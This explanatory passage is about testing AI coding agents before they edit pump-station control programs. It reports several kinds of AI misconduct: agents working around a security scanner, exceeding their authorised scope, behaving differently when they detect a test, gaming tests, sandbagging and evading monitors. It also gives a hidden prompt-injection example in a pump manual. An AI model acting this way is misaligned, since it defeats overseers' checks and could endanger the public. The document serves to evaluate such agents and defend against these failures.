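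An agent's performance can depend heavily on parts of its configuration other than the model. In *RAC*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 98 circuit-board design tasks, which involved placing components, connecting them or repairing a faulty layout. When the models wrote the exact position of every component and wire, an average of 23.2% of the boards met all the requirements. The average rose to 90.9% when the models stated only relations, such as that a capacitor should sit close to a certain chip, and conventional software worked out the positions.

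The choice of model mattered much less. With relations, eight of the nine models scored between 89.8% and 95.9%, higher than any model scored in any other arrangement. Letting the models do their arithmetic in a programming language, while they still wrote the positions themselves, did not help; the average was 21.0%.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar but less uniform effect in factory scheduling. They used 30 published problems in which each job's steps must happen in order and no machine can do two things at once. A schedule passed if it obeyed these rules and took at most 1.25 times as long as the best known one. When the models stated priorities and left the timing to a scheduling program, 260 of 270 schedules passed. When the models wrote code, which was allowed to call the same program, 161 passed. Two of the models passed all 30 problems either way, so the contractor cannot assume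 that a better interface will help its own agent.

The contractor might let the agent choose pump settings and have ordinary software insert them into an approved program template. The contractor should then run the template once without the agent. If the template alone passes most of the tasks, the trial is measuring the template rather than the agent's choices. Zheng and colleagues included a similar control, in which the scheduling program ran without any choices from a model.

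Nobody should revise the agent's instructions after a failure and then continue the trial, because the revised agent would be a new configuration. The contractor also needs to develop the agent on different tasks from those in the final trial, as in the qualification of weld-inspection software.

### Building private work samples

A work sample is a test task taken from, or closely modelled on, the real job. The contractor's archive is the obvious source, since each past change request comes with the earlier program and the change an engineer eventually made. The contractor must keep the finished version out of the agent's reach, or the agent could pass by copying it. The vendor's contract should also prohibit it from training models on the tasks.

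Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend that each test case specify the setting (including the request, tools and reference documents), the criteria for an acceptable result, and the method of marking. They expect a company's collection to grow to hundreds of cases. While preparing their own, they found that GKN's written procedure left out steps that experienced engineers did from habit, and the agent could not follow the procedure until these were added. The contractor may find similar gaps. For example, everyone in the office may know that one station's level sensor reads 20 centimetres too high, though nobody has written it down.

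Most of the tasks should be selected at random from past requests, so that the results represent ordinary work. The contractor should add two kinds of task that a random selection would rarely include, and report the results for these separately.

One kind of test contains a planted fault that is easy to miss, like the imperial units in the GKN trial. At the pumping stations, the contractor could supply a data sheet for a pump that the utility has since replaced. The contractor could also ask the agent for a small change to a program in which someone has already altered a cut-off to require two wet sensors instead of one, as at Taum Sauk. The test would be whether the agent mentions the alteration.

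In the other kind of task, the agent should leave the program unchanged and ask a sensible question. The request might set a drainage pump's stop level above its start level, omit the depth of the well, or call for a change to an emergency cut-off, which is outside the scope. Each of these tasks needs a similar-looking counterpart in which the request is complete and the agent should go ahead. Otherwise, an agent could get full marks by querying every request, which would make it useless in practice.

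The tasks should look like everyday requests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The agent attempts each one several times, always from a fresh copy and with no memory of earlier attempts. The test network should have no connection to the live stations.

### Marking the results

Software can do much of the marking. A simulator can run each pump program through rising water, power cuts and frozen readings far faster than an engineer could, and applies the same standard every time. The marking software must be independent of whatever produced the work. Zheng and colleagues' checkers measured the finished circuit boards directly instead of relying on the layout software's report of which relations it had achieved.

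The checks should cover the particular request as well as the general rules. In another of Zheng and colleagues' arrangements, the models passed on only broad requirements and the software made all the layout decisions. The average fell to 74.0%, and the researchers note that software working this way can produce a valid board that lacks the relation the customer wanted. Similarly, a pump program might never let the well overflow but still fail to alternate the pumps as requested to even out wear.

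Engineers have to judge what a simulator cannot, such as whether a colleague could understand the program in five years' time and whether the agent changed more than it needed to. They should not know who wrote each change, so the contractor can copy METR's method of mixing the agent's changes with human-written ones and removing the names. If the engineers accept 80% of the human changes and 72% of the agent's, the agent's acceptance rate is 90% of the human rate, which is more informative than the 72% alone. If they accept only half of the human changes, they probably disagree about what counts as good work and should settle that first.

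Some companies use another AI model to mark results because engineers cannot read thousands of them. In the GKN trial, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each script had dealt with all four differences in the data, while a conventional program compared the final figures with a reference answer. A human expert reviewed the model's ten verdicts and agreed with every one. But all ten scripts were correct, so the agreement does not show that the model would have recognised a bad script. The agent ran on the same model, which adds a risk that both make the same mistake, though the numerical comparison reduces it. The contractor should test an AI marker with planted errors before relying on it, as it would a human reviewer.

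Examiners should also check how the agent reached its result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends assessing the whole course of a task, since an agent can produce a correct program even if it switched off a failing test along the way and switched it back on afterwards.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much an engineer can depend on them, and researchers have begun to measure that difference directly.

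Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. Agent A succeeds nine times in ten on every task, failing at random. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a consistency measure that distinguishes them. For each task, the tester finds the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculates (2*p* − 1)². The score is the average of these values over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent gets the same result on every run of a given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Agent A scores 0.8², or 0.64, and Agent B scores 1.

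Agent B is easier to use safely, because the contractor can identify the kind of task it fails and exclude that kind from the authorised scope. The contractor can't do this for Agent A, which has only a 43% chance of getting eight tasks in a row right (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The contractor still needs to check accuracy, because an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1 for consistency.

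*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also defines measures of robustness, predictability and safety. The results in the right-hand column are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example at the pumping stations |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate, up to a maximum of 1 | 72% when the simulator crashes midway, 90% normally: 0.8 |
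| Calibration | Difference between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate | The agent is 95% sure of 100 drafts, and 80 are right: a gap of 15 points |
| Discrimination | Chance that a successful run had higher stated confidence than a failed one | 0.5 is no better than guessing; 1 is perfect |
| Compliance | Share of runs that break none of the listed rules | 297 of 300 runs stay within the permitted files: 0.99 |

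Calibration and discrimination both concern the agent's confidence, but discrimination matters more to a reviewer. An agent that is 80% sure of everything and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet the reviewer cannot use its confidence to decide which drafts to examine first. Compliance scores also need careful reading, because an agent could score 0.99 and still have changed an emergency cut-off in the three runs that did not comply.

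*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. Broadly, these mean that the agent can recover when something goes wrong and that people stay in control of it. The contractor could test both by interrupting the agent halfway through an edit, checking that it stops, and restoring the program as it was before the edit.

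### How many clean trials are enough?

Even if the agent makes no harmful error in any of its trials, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a small number of trials can easily miss an uncommon error.

If an agent fails at a rate *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When an agent does so, statisticians usually take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% as the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would make the result even less likely. The limit is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

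| Clean independent trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

After ten clean runs, GKN's agent could therefore still fail about one time in four, even on the one scenario it attempted. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare these figures with the standards for aircraft materials, where the strictest level requires 95% confidence that at least 99% of samples are strong enough, which corresponds to 299 clean runs. But they recommend only three runs of each case during development and at least ten before use, with more for critical tasks or agents that act more independently. They accept fewer runs because each one costs money and an engineer still reviews the output. Ten runs will expose a plainly unreliable agent, but they are far too few to justify dropping the review.

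Suppose the contractor makes 500 changes a year. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent would produce five harmful drafts, and a reviewer who catches four in five would let one through.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks fails half as often as the 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance. The contractor could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, which would support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The contractor must choose between these plans before starting the trials. If it repeated the 299 trials until one set had no failures, an agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

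### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and ten runs of the same task are not independent. If the agent misreads a request once, it will probably misread it again.

Suppose the contractor builds 30 tasks, runs each ten times and sees no failures in 300 runs. How well these results support a failure rate below 1% depends on the correlation between runs of the same task. A correlation of 0 means the result of one run gives no information about the others, and 1 means all runs of a task end the same way.

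With *m* runs of each task and a correlation of *r*, the tester divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. For ten runs of each task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are therefore worth about 55 independent trials, which is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5.5%.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials | Clean result supports a rate below about |
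|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 300 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 tasks, 100 runs each | 3,000 | 59 | 5% |
| 60 tasks, 5 runs each | 300 | 100 | 3% |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | 300 | 150 | 2% |
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | 1% |

Adding new tasks helps a great deal, but running the same 30 tasks ten times as often adds almost nothing. The contractor still needs some repetition to measure consistency, so a sensible compromise would be to build as many different tasks as it can and run each one two or three times.

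The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a trial with no failures cannot test it, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The contractor can estimate the correlation from the development tasks, where the agent presumably failed more often. If the correlation were 1, the 30 tasks would count as 30 trials and would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Different tasks can also be related. A single misunderstanding could affect the results of all thirty requests about the same station, or all 300 variations that a program generated from one original. A trial's result applies only to work like the tasks in it, however large the trial is.

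### What to do about rare, severe failures

At 500 changes a year, an error that disables a cut-off in one change out of 1,000 would happen about once every two years, which is far too often for a fault that could flood a neighbourhood. The contractor would need 2,995 independent trials without such an error to rule out even that rate, which is six years' worth of changes. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take sixty years' worth. Nobody could write that many different realistic tasks, even though computers could run that many simulations.

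An organisation can learn more from each trial of an agent by concentrating on dangerous situations, much as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. Suppose one job in 100 involves a sensor that can freeze. If the agent handles 59 different tasks of this kind without error, its failure rate on them is probably below 5%. Frozen sensors would then cause errors in fewer than one in 2,000 jobs (5% of 1%). The agent would have to handle almost 6,000 randomly selected jobs without error to support the same figure. The calculation depends on knowing how common such jobs are, and it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

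For the worst errors, the contractor should rely on barriers that work whatever the agent does. It can make the cut-off code read-only and have a simple program reject any draft in which that code differs from the approved version. An engineer can test this program thoroughly because it makes one narrow check and always produces the same result for the same input. The station can also have a float switch, wired separately from the controller, that stops the incoming flow or sounds an alarm when the water gets too high.

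Several imperfect barriers together can make failures rarer than any trial of the agent could demonstrate. Suppose testing indicates that fewer than 1% of the agent's drafts could cause an overflow, the reviewer misses one in five of those, and the float switch fails once in 100 demands. If these failures are independent, fewer than one change in 50,000 would lead to an overflow. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is plausible for a separately wired switch but much less so for a reviewer who reads the agent's persuasive explanation before looking at the code.

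### Working in parallel, then on probation

Future requests may differ from the past ones used in the trial, so an agent that passes should next work on live requests without affecting them. It drafts each change on a copy while an engineer who has not seen the draft does the job as usual. Someone who wrote neither version then compares the two. When they differ, the mistake may be in the engineer's version, which is also useful for the contractor to know.

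At 500 changes a year, six weeks of parallel work would provide nearly 60 new tasks. If the agent completed all of them without a harmful error, that would be evidence that its failure rate is below about 5%. This bound is weaker than the trial's, but the tasks are real, and nobody could have prepared the agent for them.

Parallel work cannot show how people and the agent affect each other, because nobody is using the agent's drafts yet. During a probation period, the contractor starts to use them, at first only for a few stations where an error would do little harm. An engineer reviews every change, and the contractor decides in advance how many changes must go well before the period ends and which errors would end it early.

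A limited start is worthwhile because it can expose failures that earlier tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported finding such failures when its staff used a new long-running model. In one case, the model deliberately worked around a security scanner in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. During probation, the contractor's reviewers should likewise read some complete logs as well as the finished drafts.

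### How OpenAI reviews a model before each stage

AI developers also have to decide when a new model is ready for wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the stages in detail:

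- **Research.** The model trains without internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm.
- **Staff use.** The model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Beforehand, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. It also replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave in them.
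- **Public release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, including automated attacks on its newest models, and brings in outside testers for the most capable ones. It also goes back over the warnings that its monitoring raised during staff use.

The safeguards change with the stage because the model's access changes. A contractor can likewise ask for new evidence whenever it gives an agent another permission, even if the model stays the same. It could also easily copy the practice of replaying recorded sessions, by running last year's requests through each new model a vendor offers.

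OpenAI largely judges its own work. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. In an earlier description of its procedures, OpenAI said the group reads one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. OpenAI therefore has much the same conflict of interest as a power company that tests its own reactor operators. The contractor has a smaller conflict if the team that built the agent also decides whether it passed. An engineer from outside the team should make that decision.

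OpenAI also reviews models for a different purpose from the contractor's. It looks mainly for serious misuse and for models that act against their developers' intentions, so a model could pass every stage and still be poor at programming pumps. No single method is sufficient even for detecting these dangers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring, simulated use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each.

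### Making a safety case

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power bring this kind of evidence together in safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. It regards full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached, because new and unexpected behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

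The contractor has an easier task because it only has to argue about one configuration and a narrow scope. In its safety case, it might claim that letting the agent draft single-pump changes will not make an overflow more likely. It would argue that the agent cannot alter the cut-offs, that the agent made no harmful errors in a trial of 300 different tasks, that an engineer reviews every draft, and that a separately wired switch protects the station if all of this fails. Each part needs its own evidence, such as the access settings, the trial results, a count of the planted errors that reviewers caught, and the switch's maintenance record.

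Writing the argument out makes it easier to find flaws in, and the contractor should ask an engineer who took no part in the trial to look for them. That engineer might find that 40 of the 300 tasks came from a single station, or that nobody has tested the float switch since 2023. The contractor should resolve such objections before the agent drafts its first real change, and keep a record of the objections and answers.

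## Which assumptions behind human licensing fail for AI agents?

A state board may never test an engineer again after granting a licence, but the contractor wants a 300-task trial, a probation period and a separately wired float switch before its agent drafts a change to one pump. The extra caution is reasonable because licensing relies on assumptions that boards seldom test, since they are usually true of people. Candidates who can answer the examination questions can usually do related work, and they behave much the same a week later. Different engineers make different mistakes. They can tell a client's instructions from a sentence in a manual, and they don't want to lose their licences. All of these assumptions are weaker for agents, although some hold less well for people than one might expect.

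### Does success at one task predict success at another?

An examination covers a small part of an engineer's work, but it is still useful because people tend to learn related skills together. A candidate who can size one pump can probably size another and read its data sheet.

An agent's ability at one task is a weaker guide to its ability at another than a human engineer's is. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents finished OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the figures for August 1 to October 18, 2026. The agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, for signs of trouble. The estimate was only 25% for tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the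 software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. On an examination that drew half its questions from each kind of task, the agents would have scored 52%, which poorly describes their ability at either.

Task length seems to have mattered less than task type. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This gap of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the 54-point gap between monitoring and serving code, though the serving tasks were longer, which could explain some of the larger gap.

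People are uneven too, and these figures cover only agents, so they can't show that agents are more uneven than people. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and the monitoring tasks they picked may have been easier than the serving tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, but that researchers had changed what they delegated, so better choices of task could explain part of the gain.

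The PLCWorld tests don't have this problem because every model attempted the same tasks. GPT-5.5 still did far worse on the hard ones, so the contractor can't assume an agent that explains pump programs well can also write them.

Licensing also assumes that judgement comes with skill. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement, even though the agents completed nearly half of the shorter tasks. An agent might similarly write a correct program for a pump that the utility ought to replace.

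### Does an agent behave the same way after the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, a trial is a misleading guide to how it will behave at work. Airline captains may also fly more carefully with an examiner in the cockpit, but regulators have long experience of how people behave under examination, while research on how models behave under testing is much newer.

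A model's internal activity can carry information about whether it is being tested, even when the model doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. It reused 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), in which one prompt announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two. It then used this difference to tell benchmark questions from real conversations. Given one of each, the method picked out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing, when applied at the point in the network where it worked best.

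The written answers showed much less evidence of awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read them, and it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal is not conclusive, because the method may partly have detected differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations. But an examiner who searches an agent's log for remarks like "this looks like a test" could easily miss this awareness when it is present.

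Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while doing the original task, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two relevant studies. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how often 25 models complied with requests in situations that suggested training and in situations that suggested ordinary use. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated awareness had a limited effect on their behaviour.

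Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests the opposite. Its researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be, although the alteration may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues report that the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

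The effect probably varies between models, so the contractor can't rely on a reassuring result from another model. It should worry more about conduct than about skill. Recognising a test won't help an agent write a correct pump program if the agent lacks the ability, but it could lead the agent to leave prohibited files alone only during the trial. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of capability.

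The contractor can look for such a difference by giving the agent the same task in two forms. One has obvious signs of a trial, such as a station called "Test 1", and the other looks like an ordinary request. If the agent stays within its permitted files more often in the first form, the trial overstates its compliance.

The contractor can also measure how recognisable its tests are to a given model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for this that work with any test compatible with Inspect, a widely used framework for evaluating models. A low score would be reassuring about that model, but the contractor would need to repeat the measurement for a new one.

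### Can an agent score well without doing the job?

Specification gaming means getting a high score in a way that the person who set the task did not intend. Suppose the contractor marks pump programs by how rarely the well overflows in a simulator. An agent could get a better score by improving the program or by raising the level at which the simulator records an overflow. People cheat in examinations too, but they can seldom edit the marking scheme. A coding agent often works on the same computer as the tests, so it may be able to change them.

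Newer models may be much less prone to overstepping in this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Tested without the safeguards in OpenAI's released products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases and the later GPT-6 Astra in none.

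This large improvement suggests that developers can train models to respect limits, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and gives evaluation awareness as one reason.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in their tasks more often when they put more effort into reasoning, with large differences between models. The contractor should therefore repeat its conduct tests if it raises an agent's reasoning setting to get better programs.

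OpenAI distinguishes a model that reasons about how someone will grade or monitor its work from one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. An examiner needs the same distinction when assessing an agent. A sensible engineer would ask which conditions a pump program must satisfy, but would not delete the frozen-sensor test.

A model can also score below its actual ability. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This matters most to developers who test for dangerous abilities, because a low score could make a model seem safer than it is. It matters less to the contractor, who would reject an agent that performed badly.

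### Do agents make separate mistakes?

A second engineer's check is valuable partly because the second engineer probably won't make the same mistake as the first. If an agent and its checker tend to miss the same faults, adding the checker helps much less.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If their individual error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the joint rate is:

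*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 4.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) to 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Chance that the second misses a fault the first missed |
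|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

The last column matters most in practice. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still catches nine faults in ten overall, but fewer than half of those the first checker missed.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often programs written by AI agents fail on the same inputs. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program, but used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language to produce one version each. They then ran the 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

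Many of the faulty versions made the same geometric mistake. The specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Switching to another company's agent often didn't change which inputs failed. Of 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

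The human programmers in 1986 also made many of the same mistakes as one another, so correlated failure is not unique to AI, but it may be stronger among models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting is also quite different from engineering.

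Copies of an agent can also share errors in a way that people cannot. If a utility employs 40 engineers, one who misunderstands frozen sensors will affect only some of its stations. But if 40 copies of one agent do the work, they may all have the same misunderstanding, as may the copies that other contractors use.

### How much do more checkers help?

One remedy is to use several models from different companies and accept the majority's answer. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

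The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The calculation that reduced the contractor's 300 repeated runs to 55 independent trials reduces the nine models' votes to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

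A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. When models erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so strong agreement among them was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared.

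Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Some of the excess could come from faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong. But it could also come from a few problems that mislead every model, and adding another checker of the same kind would not catch those errors.

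In the coding experiment, Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and took the majority's output, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times because at least two of their three members shared a fault. Voting therefore protects better against an agent's occasional, unusually bad output than against a misunderstanding that several agents share.

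Choosing a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will catch the first model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge factual claims and read their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

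Making checkers more accurate may reduce joint misses more than making their errors less correlated. In the example with two checkers, halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces joint misses from 5.5% to about 3.3%, while halving both miss rates to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.5, reduces them to 2.6%. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among individually accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that other models also make.

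The contractor should therefore test the pair of checkers it plans to use by planting faults and counting how many get past both. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "this program stops the pump when the reading freezes" and "this program does not stop the pump when the reading freezes". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a clean result is only mildly reassuring.

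### Can an agent tell instructions from material?

Licensing examinations don't test whether an engineer would obey an instruction in a pump manual to "ignore your supervisor and delete the high-water alarm", because nobody doubts that the engineer would refuse. An AI agent is less dependable because its language model receives the engineer's request, the company's procedures and the text of the manual as a single stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority over others, but a model can still treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

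Security researchers call such an attack prompt injection. OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which text from a third party redirects the agent. Indirect attacks are the greater concern at the pumping stations because the contractor's engineers have no reason to attack their own agent, while a data sheet could come from almost anywhere.

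An attacker might upload a manual to a parts supplier's website containing an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to remove the delay before a pump restarts. An engineer gives the agent this manual and asks it to update the pump's start level. The agent extracts all the text, including the line the engineer can't see, and makes both changes. The draft looks like a normal edit with one extra adjustment, which the reviewer may assume the engineer requested.

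The text doesn't have to be malicious. An old commissioning procedure might include an instruction to bypass a cut-off before starting the pump, which was correct for one supervised test in 2014. A person would probably understand that the instruction no longer applied.

Models have become much better at resisting such text. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, so the attacks' success rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 476. Ordinary manuals are far less hostile than these tests, so a contractor might work for years without an incident.

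However, an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also trained the model against automated attacks developed with the same general approach as the test, so a person with a new idea might succeed more often. Employees fall for forged emails too, and the way companies handle this also suits agents. They still let employees read email, but they require a second approval for large payments so that a deceived employee can't complete one alone.

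### What replaces the threat of losing a licence?

A licensed engineer who seals careless work risks losing income and standing, although it's hard to measure how much this threat improves engineering. The threat doesn't reliably carry over to agents. The contractor can disable an agent's account, but this protects the stations by stopping the agent's work, rather than by making the agent more careful beforehand. A model has no career to lose, and its next session will have no record of an earlier suspension unless someone adds one to its instructions or memory.

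Observation can still influence some models. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found that when models judged that someone was observing their outputs, they shifted towards the behaviour they inferred training would reward. An organisation shouldn't rely on this effect, which looks a little like deterrence, because an agent that behaves well when it detects observation may behave worse when it fails to detect any.

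For AI agents, training partly replaces the deterrence that licensing relies on for people, because a developer can reward a model for respecting limits before anyone uses it. The fall from 48% to zero in OpenAI's scope test shows how much can change between two models. The contractor can't do this training itself, so it has to rely on the vendor and then test the result.

Monitoring supplies some of the enforcement. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, and an internal system alerts staff who can stop the work. In tests where OpenAI told the model to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors, and its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. These tests were deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors, and OpenAI found that the model broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Still, monitors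 that rely on a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve.

Deterrence still works on the people and companies around the agent. The engineer who seals the change can lose a licence, and a vendor whose agent floods a neighbourhood can lose customers. These penalties encourage the right people to take care, but they come after the damage and don't affect what the agent does during a task.

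### How are agents easier to test than people?

Agents also have advantages as candidates, most obviously that they can attempt far more tests than people can. A pilot has time for only a few simulated engine failures in a session, while OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison on this scale can reveal differences in uncommon behaviour that a trial of 300 tasks would miss.

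In the coding experiment, each program ran on a million inputs, but each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The experiment therefore provides excellent evidence about those programs but very little about how the same agents would handle another specification. Similarly, if a contractor runs one agent-written pump program through a million simulated storms, the results provide very little evidence about how the agent would handle a different pump specification.

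An agent can also start every attempt with no memory of the last one. A person who retakes a test has learned from the first attempt, so examiners have to write new questions. The contractor can give the agent the same task a month later. If the pattern of results changes, the contractor can attribute this to a change in the configuration, provided it ran the task often enough to allow for random variation and kept everything else the same.

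Complete logs let an examiner see which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and in what order. Few organisations could record a person's work in such detail, and few employees would accept it. But the record often lacks some of the model's reasoning, which the examiner would most like to see, because vendors may withhold it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* had only limited access to the reasoning of most of the models it examined.

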